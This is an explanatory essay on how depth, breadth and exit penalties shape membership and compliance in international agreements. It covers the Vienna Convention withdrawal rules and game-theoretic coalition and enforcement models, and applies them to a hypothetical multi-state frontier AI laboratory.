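# Depth, breadth and exit penalties in international agreements, and what they imply for a joint AI lab

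## What depth, breadth and exit terms are

International agreements differ in depth (how much they require of members), breadth (how many states join) and exit terms (what a member loses by leaving). Negotiators write the requirements and exit terms, and governments read both before deciding whether to sign.

Suppose eight states want to build an advanced AI laboratory together. Each would contribute money, chips and engineers over many years, and each worries that another will learn what it can and then leave to build its own. So they write a heavy exit penalty into the draft treaty, under which a departing member pays a large sum and loses its claim on everything the laboratory has made. Six states sign. The other two, one of which makes equipment the laboratory badly needs, decline because a future government might have good reasons to leave. None of the six will leave, but their laboratory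 is worse without the other two. Do harsher exit terms reduce membership in this way, and how harsh can they get before that loss outweighs the gain in stability?

A joint AI lab would be owned and governed by several states together and would develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day. None is operating yet. The closest thing to one is the European Future AI Lab. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that seven European countries launched it in Paris in December 2026 as a non-profit venture of governments and companies. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

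### Three properties of an agreement

Depth is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The definition comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which uses it to argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishments. For example, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of certain developed countries, whereas the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 had encouraged its members to stabilise their emissions. Kyoto was deep for a country that had to close power stations to meet its limit, but it had no depth for a country whose emissions would have stayed under the limit anyway, however strict the wording looked.

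This makes depth hard to measure, since nobody observes what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggested comparing against conditions at signature or a projection of the earlier trend, though they admitted both were crude. Other authors define depth more broadly. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, include the specificity of obligations and the arrangements for monitoring, and for that reason doubt that there is a simple trade-off between depth and participation. It helps to keep monitoring separate from depth, because monitoring is a way of holding states to a demand, and members can closely monitor a demand that burdens none of them.

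Breadth is the number of states that join an agreement, or the share of the relevant capacity that its members hold. It does not include the range of subjects covered, which *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, treats as closer to depth. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on lowering tariffs, began with 23 members. According to Gilligan (2004), these were about 60 percent of the states that then had market economies, and they accounted for a much larger share of world trade. The early GATT therefore looks broader when measured by share of trade than by number of members. For a joint AI lab, the share of capacity probably matters more, because one state that makes the best chips may add more than ten that make none.

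Exit terms are all of an agreement's rules on leaving. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect people in wartime, a state's withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice, but a state that is at war when it gives notice stays bound until peace is made. An exit penalty is narrower. It is a loss that the agreement itself imposes on a member for leaving. Leaving can also damage a state's reputation or provoke a neighbour into raising tariffs. Negotiators may count on these consequences, but they are not exit penalties because the agreement does not impose them.

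### Staying out, leaving, cheating and escaping

A government that dislikes a treaty can decline to join. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that governs other treaties, an agreement creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented. A state therefore joins only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside, a condition theorists call the participation constraint.

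Leaving a treaty lawfully is different from breaking its rules, though scholars long conflated the two. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) distinguishes them. A state that leaves lawfully announces its departure publicly and follows the treaty's exit procedure. Its former partners cannot bring it before the treaty's tribunal for what it does after the departure takes effect, or respond to that conduct with the reciprocal non-compliance that international law permits against a violator. They can, however, try to cut it off from the benefits of membership.

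A member that breaks the rules remains a member and keeps its duties, and it often hides the breach. If the other members discover a serious breach, Article 60 allows them, by unanimous agreement, to suspend the treaty or to end it in their relations with the offender. The same applies to a state that leaves without meeting the conditions for withdrawal, because it is still legally a member and is in breach if it stops performing its duties.

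An escape clause lets a member suspend a duty for a time without leaving the agreement. The GATT had one for governments whose industries were suffering from a surge of imports. A government that used it had to compensate the members it harmed or accept retaliation of equal size.

The distinctions matter when designing a penalty because states can substitute one of these acts for another. If the penalty for leaving rises, a government that has turned against the agreement may stay and cheat, or stay and do nothing. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists withholding funds and not taking part in treaty activities among the informal ways in which states loosen their commitments. A joint lab that has kept all ten of its members for ten years may still have four that stopped sending engineers long ago.

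### The law when a treaty is silent

Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties with no rule on ending or leaving them. A state may withdraw from such a treaty only if there is evidence that the parties meant to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

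"The nature of the treaty" is a vague phrase because the drafters disagreed. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes the dispute in the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepared the text. Gerald Fitzmaurice wanted to presume, with some exceptions, that a treaty with no exit terms lasts until all its parties agree to end it. Humphrey Waldock preferred to list treaties by type. Under his proposal, states could leave treaties for technical or scientific cooperation and the founding treaties of international organisations, but peace and disarmament treaties would bind them indefinitely. The commission's members disagreed about the lists, and Article 56 was the compromise.

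A joint AI lab would have fitted badly into Waldock's lists. Its treaty would found an organisation for scientific cooperation, which points towards a right to leave. But if the treaty also limited what members may build at home, it would start to look like a disarmament treaty. If the founders said nothing about withdrawal, whether members had a right to leave would still be unsettled when one of them wanted to.

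State practice does not settle whether a state can leave a treaty that has no exit clause. North Korea tried to leave one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1997. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report as a member. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies walked out of the World Health Organization, which had no exit clause either. They returned within a few years, and the organisation treated the episode as a pause in participation. Helfer notes that states returning in this way often pay part of the dues for the missing years. Having no right to leave did not keep the Soviet Union and its allies in the organisation, though it may have affected the terms on which they returned.

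A government could also plead that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 makes this hard. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. A drop in the lab's value for money would be very unlikely to meet these conditions on its own.

Under Article 70, a state that leaves is free of future duties but keeps the rights and obligations that arose during its membership, so it must still pay any overdue contributions. Under Article 68, a state may take back its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, so it can use the notice as a bargaining move.

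### The terms that negotiators write

Many treaties contain an exit clause, so the default rule does not apply to them. Helfer cites a study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau in which 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties had one. Almost all the human rights treaties had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

The most common exit term is a notice period, the time between a state's announcement that it is leaving and the end of its obligations, which is usually six or twelve months. The state must keep meeting its obligations during this period and is responsible for any violation it commits. Some clauses add a lock-in period, an initial period of years when no member may give notice. Others allow withdrawal only at fixed intervals or after a particular event. Arms control treaties tend to require states to give reasons for leaving. Under the Anti-Ballistic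 Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States or the Soviet Union could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Each government judged this for itself, so the requirement obliged it to explain its withdrawal but did little to restrict it.

These terms mostly delay a departure. Negotiators can also agree on consequences that follow it. Some obligations may survive the exit. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, points out that investment treaties commonly protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a party ends the treaty. A departing party may also forfeit rights, such as a share in common assets or access to what the members produce, or it may have to pay. When Britain left the European Union, part of the dispute was over a bill that Alex Barker, writing for the Centre for European Reform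 in 2017, put at €60 billion.

A bill of that kind may be an existing debt rather than a penalty. If a state promised the money before it decided to leave, it still owes the money under Article 70, and it would have owed the same sum had it stayed. The distinction could be hard to draw in a lab that orders data centres years ahead. A departing member's share of a construction contract it approved is a debt, but a surcharge on that share is an exit penalty. Losing the finished building is also an exit penalty if the member has already paid for it.

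Financial penalties for leaving seem to be rare. Helfer observed in 2005 that few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten them, so negotiators have to rely on reputation, pressure from outside the treaty and denying the treaty's benefits to members that leave.

### Public goods and club goods

Whether members can exclude outsiders from an agreement's benefits depends on what the agreement produces. A public good benefits outsiders too. When a group of states cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, the climate improves for everyone, including states that refused to join or have since left. This makes staying out attractive, because outsiders get the benefit without the expense. Scott Barrett starts from this problem in his models of environmental treaties and finds that deep agreements attract few members.

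A club good is one that members can keep to themselves. A lab's output could be a club good, since the members decide who may use its models and computers. *Building CERN for AI*, a proposal from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes tiers of membership so that the lab could admit more countries later and still protect sensitive technology. A country that leaves loses access to the club good, which acts as an exit penalty even if the treaty doesn't set one.

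A lab would probably produce both kinds of good. If it published a method that made AI systems safer, outsiders would benefit from it as they do from cleaner air. It is also easier to exclude a departing member from what the lab will make than from what it has already made. The member can lose access to next year's model, but its engineers will keep what they have learned.

### Two effects of one penalty

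An exit penalty affects a state's decision to join partly by reassuring it that the others will stay. A government that expects its partners to leave has little reason to put its best people into a shared project. Helfer makes the same point about treaties in general, arguing that states that want to cooperate invest less when they fear that others may quit.

The penalty also makes a state worse off if joining turns out to be a mistake. No state knows when it signs whether membership will still suit it in ten years, and an easy exit is a kind of insurance in case it does not. Helfer argues, from reasoning rather than measurement, that more states will ratify a treaty with this insurance than one without it, other things being equal. Other things are not quite equal here, because a heavier penalty also changes what a state can expect from its partners.

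A state's refusal to sign is not always a loss, because a strict exit clause can keep out governments that were never serious about complying, as Helfer also notes. Some exits are opportunistic, meaning that a state leaves to exploit what the others have contributed, for example by taking the lab's methods home and building a rival. Others are hardship exits, in which membership has become harmful to the state for reasons it did not choose, such as a financial crisis. A clause written to deter opportunistic exits may also keep out governments that fear hardship but do not plan to exploit the others. Negotiators would like to penalize only opportunistic exits, but a notice of withdrawal is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date and no reasons.

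## Theory of joining: why deep agreements attract few members

Economists have mostly studied the decision to join an agreement using models in which states can leave without penalty. The standard result is that hardly any state wants to be a member if the members do what is best for them as a group. The models describe pollution treaties, so the result applies most directly to agreements that produce a public good.

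### The two-stage game

The standard model has two stages. Each state first decides on its own whether to join. The members then choose contributions that maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider maximises its own payoff. Economists took this structure from research on price-fixing cartels, where a firm that stays out still profits from the high prices.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied it to treaties. Barrett assumed that no third party can enforce a treaty between states, so an agreement has to be one its members want to keep.

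Such an agreement must be internally stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable, meaning that no outsider would do better by joining. The test for internal stability assumes that when a member leaves, the remaining members keep cooperating but choose their contributions afresh for a group that is one state smaller. Most disputes about the model are about this assumption.

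### Why the coalition stops at three

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a version that can be solved by hand. All states are identical. Let *x* be how far a state cuts its emissions below their level without an agreement, so a larger *x* means a deeper agreement. The cut costs the state *bx*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Each unit is worth *c* to each of the other states.

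With *m* members, a unit cut by one member benefits *m* − 1 others. The group therefore wants each member to keep cutting until the next unit costs (*m* − 1)*c*. Since the next unit costs *bx*, each member contributes

*x* = (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*.

Suppose one of the *m* members considers staying out. It would save the whole cost of its contribution, which is (*m* − 1)²*c*²/2*b*. But the other *m* − 1 members would each contribute *c*/*b* less, because they would have one fewer state to care about, and the outsider would lose (*m* − 1)*c*²/*b* as a result. Joining is worthwhile only if this loss is at least as large as the saving, which requires *m* − 1 ≤ 2, so no coalition of more than three states is stable.

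| Members (*m*) | Each contributes, in units of *c*/*b* | Payoff from joining, in units of *c*²/*b* | Payoff from staying out, in units of *c*²/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

The saving from staying out grows with the square of the number of other members, while the loss from staying out grows only in proportion to that number. Each member of a larger group contributes more because it has more partners to benefit. In a group of ten, each state contributes nine times as much as it would in a group of two, which is enough to make it prefer to stay out.

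The third member is exactly indifferent between joining and staying out, so a coalition of two is also an equilibrium. Having no agreement at all is an equilibrium too. *b* and *c* cancel out, so making cuts cheaper or pollution more harmful raises what the members contribute but doesn't bring in a fourth member.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published an example of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each country earns 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would earn 20,000, but a country that dropped out while the other nine kept cooperating would earn 32,600. The incentive to drop out disappears only when three members are left. Those three earn 4,600 each and the seven outsiders earn 6,200 each, so each member would prefer that another country had joined in its place.

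That treaty raises the world's total from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty captures about 12 percent of the possible gain. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) gives this share for *N* countries as 12(*N* − 2)/[*N*(*N* − 1)²]. With twenty countries, the share is 3 percent.

### Large treaties with little to gain

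Many real treaties have far more than three members. Economists call the mismatch the paradox of international agreements.

The number three depends on the assumed shapes of the costs and benefits. With other shapes, Barrett found stable treaties of every size, from no members to all of them. But when many countries share the resource, a treaty attracts many of them only if full cooperation would barely improve on no cooperation. According to the FAO text, this is because one country's defection hurts each of the many others only slightly, so they have no reason to respond with more than a slight change in their own conduct, and a threat to do more would not be credible. Barrett's 1994 paper reached the same conclusion with a second model, in which states interact repeatedly and can punish a country that cheats.

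Karp and Simon discuss a later example of Barrett's in which each of twenty states can cut one unit of pollution or none, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every state. If cutting a unit costs 2.5, three states gain by acting together, but two do not. Three is then the stable size, because each member knows that the others will stop if it leaves, while a fourth state already benefits from their cuts and would pay 2.5 for a further cut worth only 1 to it. If cutting a unit costs 18.5, the same reasoning gives nineteen members.

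The treaty with three members achieves more than the treaty with nineteen, producing a gain of 52.5 against 28.5. The larger treaty captures 95 percent of the possible gain and the smaller one only 15 percent, but the possible gain is 30 in the expensive case, where nineteen join, and 350 in the cheap case, where three do. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how much an agreement achieves.

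### Asking for less

So far the members have always done what is best for the group, but they could agree to do less. Suppose each member values a gain to another member only *w* times as much as an equal gain to itself, where *w* is between 0 and 1. Each member then contributes *w*(*m* − 1)*c*/*b*.

The comparison between joining and staying out works as before. A state that stays out saves *w*²(*m* − 1)²*c*²/2*b*, and it loses *w*(*m* − 1)*c*²/*b* because the others cut back. The saving shrinks with the square of *w* and the loss only with *w* itself, so a less ambitious agreement can hold more members. Joining pays as long as

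*m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

| Weight on other members (*w*) | Largest stable coalition | Each contributes, in units of *c*/*b* | Total contributed, in units of *c*/*b* | Payoff per member, in units of *c*²/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 14 |

Surprisingly, the third column shows that each member contributes 2*c*/*b* whatever the weight. Halving *w* halves what a member would do in a group of a given size, but the group grows until each member contributes as much as before. The agreement with *w* = 0.25 has three times as many members as the one with *w* = 1, and each member does just as much.

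As breadth grows in this table, depth falls relative to what the group could do, although depth measured by *x* does not. Nine states that fully counted each other's interests would contribute 8*c*/*b* each and earn 32 instead of 14. They couldn't sustain that arrangement, because any one of them would earn 56 by staying out.

The idea that asking for less can achieve more comes from Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, and Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*. In Finus's version, members agree to count only a fraction of the damage from their emissions. Finus and Maus found that modest targets can raise participation enough to make a treaty more successful, though never as successful as full cooperation. In Barrett (2002), *Consensus Treaties*, negotiators instead insist that every state take part, then choose the best level of provision that all of them will accept. Barrett showed that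 states often do better with such a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one, although the proof needs a somewhat weaker notion of rationality than usual.

Asking less of each member helps only when there are more states to attract. Suppose that only five states matter for the problem. At *w* = 0.5 all five join and earn 6 each. Lowering *w* to 0.25 halves each state's contribution but attracts nobody, since all five have already joined, and each state's payoff drops to 3.5.

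Harstad adds a second limit. Some states may join however demanding the agreement is, perhaps because they are tied to other members, as European Union countries are. With six such states and *w* = 1, each earns 12.5. At *w* = 0.5, an agreement without committed states would be stable at five members. The six already exceed that, so no seventh state joins, and the six do less and earn about 9.4 each. Three more states join only when *w* falls to 0.25, which raises the payoff to 14. If there were only eight relevant states, the six would do better to keep *w* at 1. A less demanding agreement therefore helps when many states are worth attracting and few would have joined anyway.

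The founder of a joint AI lab would probably gain little by lowering its demands to attract a twelfth member, because few governments have large amounts of money, chips or research talent to add. However, one reluctant state may have something that no other state has, a possibility that a model of identical states leaves out.

### When members may have different obligations

A more familiar reason to expect deep agreements to be narrow is that real states differ. Suppose that four keen states would contribute 3 units each, while a group of reluctant states would contribute no more than 1 each. With *b* and *c* set to 1, the four earn 4.5 each by themselves. If they lower everyone's obligation to 1 to bring in the others, they are better off only if at least three reluctant states join.

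But the keen states could keep contributing 3 and let the newcomers contribute 1. Even a single newcomer would then make them better off. Gilligan raised this objection to the idea of a trade-off in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* He argued that the trade-off follows from an assumption that authors often leave unstated, that all members must adopt the same policy.

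One target was a 1998 model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom in which members vote on a single policy. If eleven states, ranked from most to least cooperative, all join and decide by majority, they get the policy that the sixth state prefers. If only the first five join, they get the policy that the third prefers, which is deeper. Each reluctant state that joins moves the common policy closer to what it prefers.

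Gilligan replaced the vote with bargaining, in which one state proposes a separate limit for each member, and showed that a broader treaty can then also be deeper. In a numerical example, four clean states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth, dirtier state would emit 2. A treaty among the four clean states reduces their combined emissions to about 1.47, while the fifth still emits 2. If the fifth state joins, it cuts its emissions only to 1.34, but the clean states cut theirs further in return, to about 0.84 in total.

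Treaties that impose the same obligation on every member are not rare, but some treaties let obligations differ. Gilligan points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, whose members kept different levels of consumption. It began with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. The euro, by contrast, is uniform, because countries that share a currency share a money supply. During its planning, some argued that a "hard core" of countries should go ahead without the rest. Finus lists several pollution treaties with uniform demands, such as the Helsinki Protocol, which set every member a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions although the cost of cutting differed between them.

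Gilligan's argument is limited, as the article acknowledges, by the model's assumption that a treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it. A state that refuses delays the agreement for everyone, so it can't stay out and still benefit. Without this rule the dirty state would refuse, since by Gilligan's figures it would be better off if the other four went ahead alone. The argument answers the worry that reluctant states dilute an agreement, but it doesn't solve Barrett's problem, because the states in Barrett's game are identical and stay out to avoid the cost.

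A joint lab could vary only some of its terms between members. A poorer member could pay less, for example, but all members would presumably have to follow the same rules for protecting the lab's models from theft. If a state could not meet those rules, the lab would have to either weaken them for everyone or exclude that state.

### How much depends on the cost curve

Karp and Simon showed that the small-coalition result depends on a property that earlier authors had built into their examples, usually without discussion. In all those examples, the cost of an extra unit of abatement rises at a steady or accelerating rate. When benefits are linear, this property limits stable coalitions to three members, but without it a stable coalition can be of any size.

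Joining affects a new member in two ways. The newcomer first raises its own contribution to the level of the existing members, which costs it more than it gains. The whole enlarged group then raises its contributions a little further, which benefits the newcomer. In the standard model, once the group has three members, this benefit is too small to make up for the initial loss. But if costs flatten out at just the right point, one more member causes all members to contribute much more, and joining becomes worthwhile.

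Karp and Simon argue that such a flattening is natural. A country may cut its first emissions by replacing coal with gas and later ones by moving to solar power, and the combined cost curve of several technologies has steps.

Their algebra also shows how much the marginal cost curve must flatten. Starting from the standard model, a coalition of *n* states becomes stable if the cost of an extra unit rises (*n* − 2)² times more slowly beyond the level that *n* − 1 members would choose. The factor is 4 for four states and 64 for ten, and with ten states the curve must bend exactly at the level nine members would choose. A coalition of three also remains stable, so states would not necessarily form the larger one. The result refutes the claim that large and valuable agreements are impossible in this game, but it does not make them look likely.

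### What the others do when one state stays out

In the basic game, a state that stays out can count on the others to go ahead without it. Several authors have asked what happens if it can't count on that.

When one state leaves a coalition, others may follow. Harstad describes models with farsighted states, which think through the whole chain of departures. If one state leaves a coalition of five and the other four stay together, the leaver earns 12 instead of 8, again in units of *c*²/*b*. But a coalition of four is unstable, so a second state will leave too. The first leaver then faces a coalition of three and earns only 6, so it stays if it foresees this. By the same logic, coalitions of four, six and seven are unstable and a coalition of eight is stable. The size of the coalition then depends on how far ahead governments look, which is hard to observe.

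Another possibility is that the remaining members refuse to commit for long. Harstad summarises a model that he and Marco Battaglini published in 2016, in which states limit their emissions by treaty but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A state that has built wind farms can tolerate a tight limit, so its partners will give it one at the next negotiation. States foresee this and invest too little when a negotiation is near. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it makes short agreements costly.

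In Battaglini and Harstad's model, the members also choose how long the agreement lasts. If everyone they expected has joined, they sign a long one. If one state is missing, they may sign for a single period and wait for it to come back, and during that period everyone invests too little. The missing state suffers from this too, so it has a reason to join in the first place. In equilibrium, the members never have to carry out the threat of a short agreement.

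States benefit from joining a coalition of up to 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ) members, as long as χ is larger than δ. δ is the weight that states put on the next period compared with this one, and χ is the cost of green investment relative to the cost of consuming less energy. If δ is 0.9, the limit is 21 members when the two costs are equal and four when investment is twice as costly. If technology is very cheap, a short agreement wastes so much investment that the remaining members would rather sign a long one without the missing state, so their threat to sign a short one is not credible. The limit is three again if the treaty's duration is fixed in advance or if the treaty also covers investment. Harstad reports that Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach changed the timing so that short agreements no longer discouraged investment, and found that the coalition shrank back in that case too.

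Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, get large coalitions without any of these mechanisms. In their model, the states that turn up can postpone signing and try again in the next period. Suppose again that a unit of abatement costs 2.5 and is worth 1 to every state, and that δ is 0.9. Everyone expects twelve members, but only eleven appear. If the eleven sign now, each earns 8.5 per period forever, which is worth 85 today. If they wait one period for the twelfth, each earns nothing now and 9.5 per period afterwards, which is worth 85.5. They therefore prefer to wait, so the twelfth state gains nothing by holding out and joins.

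If thirteen are expected and twelve are present, the result is reversed. Signing at once is worth 95 and waiting is worth 94.5, so the twelve sign and the thirteenth benefits without contributing. In this example, every coalition size from three to twelve is an equilibrium. In general, the coalition can be any size from the smallest group that finds action worthwhile, as long as it is less than the cost-to-benefit ratio plus 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.5, only sizes three and four are possible.

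In Kováč and Schmidt's model, states form a large agreement if they expect a large one and a small agreement if they expect a small one, which makes the model hard to use for prediction. The model also assumes that states can bind themselves, so members can't leave once they have signed, although Kováč and Schmidt argue that members would not want to leave if that meant another delay and a fresh invitation to the same states. The large coalition therefore relies on a kind of lock-in, and no state in the model faces a hardship that would make it afraid of being locked in.

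Negotiators can write into a treaty what happens if states stay out. Many environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them, and Finus considers this one of the more convincing explanations for high participation. A state whose ratification is needed to reach the minimum can't free-ride by withholding it. Finus also discusses linking a treaty to a club good, such as joint research. This raises participation in the models, but Finus doubts that governments would shut a country out of a trade agreement or a defence pact for refusing to sign an environmental treaty. The link would be easier to make for a joint lab, because members would be joining for the research itself.

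### Adding duration to the trade-off

A broad agreement might still be fragile. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models states that build up a public good over time and can join or leave an agreement at any moment. As in the model with *w*, the agreement sets the weight that each member must give to the others' interests. A high weight produces an agreement that is narrow, deep and long-lived, while a low weight produces one that is broad, shallow and short-lived.

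The difference in lifespan comes from an assumed final date. As that date approaches, a contribution has less time to pay off, so more members are needed to make contributing worthwhile. Membership therefore grows until even all the states together are too few, and then contributions stop. Members who give little weight to each other stop contributing sooner.

In a numerical example with 120 countries and a final date of 10, the tight agreement has a weight of 0.8 and lasts until 9.87, while the loose one has a weight of 0.2 and lasts until 9.50. The membership formula gives the tight agreement three members at the start and the loose one six. The "short-lived" loose agreement therefore lasts only about 4 percent less time but starts with twice as many members, which helps explain why it does better for the world as a whole while it lasts. Without a final date, both agreements last forever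 and the difference in lifespan disappears.

The states in this model all leave at the same time, when contributing is no longer in their interest, and they face no penalty for leaving. They never leave because of a change of government or a financial crisis.

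## Theory of compliance: why deeper agreements need stronger penalties

A state that has joined an agreement may still break it. Harstad says compliance is arguably harder to secure than membership. If a state stays out, the members know and contribute less, but if it joins and then cheats, they keep contributing until they notice. In the 1990s, scholars disagreed about how large a role punishment plays in preventing such cheating.

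One group of scholars thought penalties had very little to do with compliance. Critics called them the managerial school because they treated a breach as a problem for the treaty's members to manage together. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states generally tend to keep their treaties, for three reasons. Officials have no time to reconsider every commitment, so ministries follow the rules by default. Governments spend years negotiating a treaty and shape it to suit them before they sign. Officials, like other people, also feel obliged to obey the law.

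On this view, most breaches are unintentional and result from vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. Threats would do little about these causes, so the school recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each member is doing.

### What a high rate of compliance can hide

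Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement is rare, but argued that this doesn't show enforcement is unimportant. They used a story about school orchestras to explain why.

A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make few mistakes in either district, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't judge the value of rehearsals by counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

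Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to violate. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that governments will keep any treaty without the threat of penalties, or that they sign only the treaties they can keep without that threat. We can tell which is true only by comparing treaties of different depth.

### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues modeled two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Each gains when the other lowers its tariff, but would rather not lower its own. A treaty commits both to the same cut. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to 100 percent tariffs.

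A country that cheats gains from one period in which its partner's tariff is low and its own is high. It then loses the treaty's benefits for as long as the suspension lasts. The treaty holds if this loss is at least as large as the gain.

As the treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer to deter cheating. Under the utility function in the article's appendix, doubling the cut quadruples a cheater's one-period gain.

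The numerical example has a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit in the next period counts for 95 percent of the same benefit now. Sustaining a 5 percent tariff cut requires the threat of a two-period suspension, in which a cheater loses about 1.85 periods' worth of the treaty's benefits. Under a permanent suspension it loses 19 periods' worth, roughly ten times as much, but even that threat supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. Two states therefore could not halve their tariffs by threatening to suspend the treaty, however long the suspension.

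The punishment is large enough if the cheater loses at least what it gained, whether or not that matches the harm done to the other side. If a member of a joint lab secretly copied a model worth billions to its own industry, a fine equal to the lab's administrative losses would look fair but would not deter anyone from copying.

This argument assumes that states are tempted to cheat. If every state wants the same thing and only needs to coordinate, as with rules for air traffic control, a treaty can be useful without enforcement. Downs and colleagues admitted that they had no direct way to measure how common each kind of problem is, so they turned to the historical record.

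### Shallow and deep treaties in practice

If Downs and colleagues were right, treaties without enforcement should mostly be shallow, and they found that many arms control treaties were. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of their launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none at the time, the Soviet Union could finish those it had started, and both could add missiles on submarines. The SALT II agreement required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Although the Montreal Protocol looked ambitious, states made most of the reductions in emissions before they had ratified it.

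The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to control pollution, had a reputation as a success for scientists who had persuaded governments to cooperate. According to Downs and colleagues, the governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the minimal targets that remained. Pollution increased. The plan fits the idea that states without enforcement agree only to what is easy, but it is a poor example of states breaking a demanding promise, since they had hardly made one.

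Where cooperation did deepen, enforcement tended to become stronger too. Under the GATT, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The trade agreement of the early 1990s removed more barriers and created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless all members reject it. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change.

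Oil pollution at sea gives a more detailed comparison. From 1954 to 1978, states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 states began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect although the tanks were expensive. The managerial school liked this example because an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. But port authorities could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and each day in port cost its operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Inspection became easier and penalties became heavier at the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which change improved compliance.

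Some treaties do not fit the pattern. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the treaty may have been less deep than it looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing and its successor would not have kept up the old production. They may well be right, but this kind of answer makes their claim hard to refute, since one can nearly always argue that a state which kept a demanding treaty would have done much the same without it. They also chose their cases as counterexamples to the managerial school, not as a representative sample, so only statistical studies can show how closely depth and enforcement go together across treaties.

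### The same condition with many members

The tariff model has two states, but Harstad derives a similar condition for any number of states, using the payoffs from the participation game. A contribution of *x* lowers the contributor's payoff by *bx*²/2 and raises each other state's payoff by *cx*. The *m* members now repeat the game forever. If any of them departs from the agreed contribution, all of them stop contributing permanently.

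A member that keeps its promise earns *c*(*m* − 1)*x* − *bx*²/2 in every period. A member that cheats contributes nothing, earns *c*(*m* − 1)*x* once, and earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the promise pays if

*c*(*m* − 1)*x* − *bx*²/2 ≥ (1 − δ)*c*(*m* − 1)*x*,

which simplifies to

*x* ≤ 2δ*c*(*m* − 1)/*b*.

The limit on depth rises with patience and with the number of members. The group would like each member to contribute (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*, and it can sustain this if δ is at least one half. This condition is not very demanding, since with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, δ falls below one half only if cheating stays hidden for more than thirteen years. The tariff model predicts far less cooperation at the same discount factor, because its payoffs make cheating more attractive relative to the treaty. The effect has the same direction in both models, but neither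 gives a number that could be applied to a real treaty.

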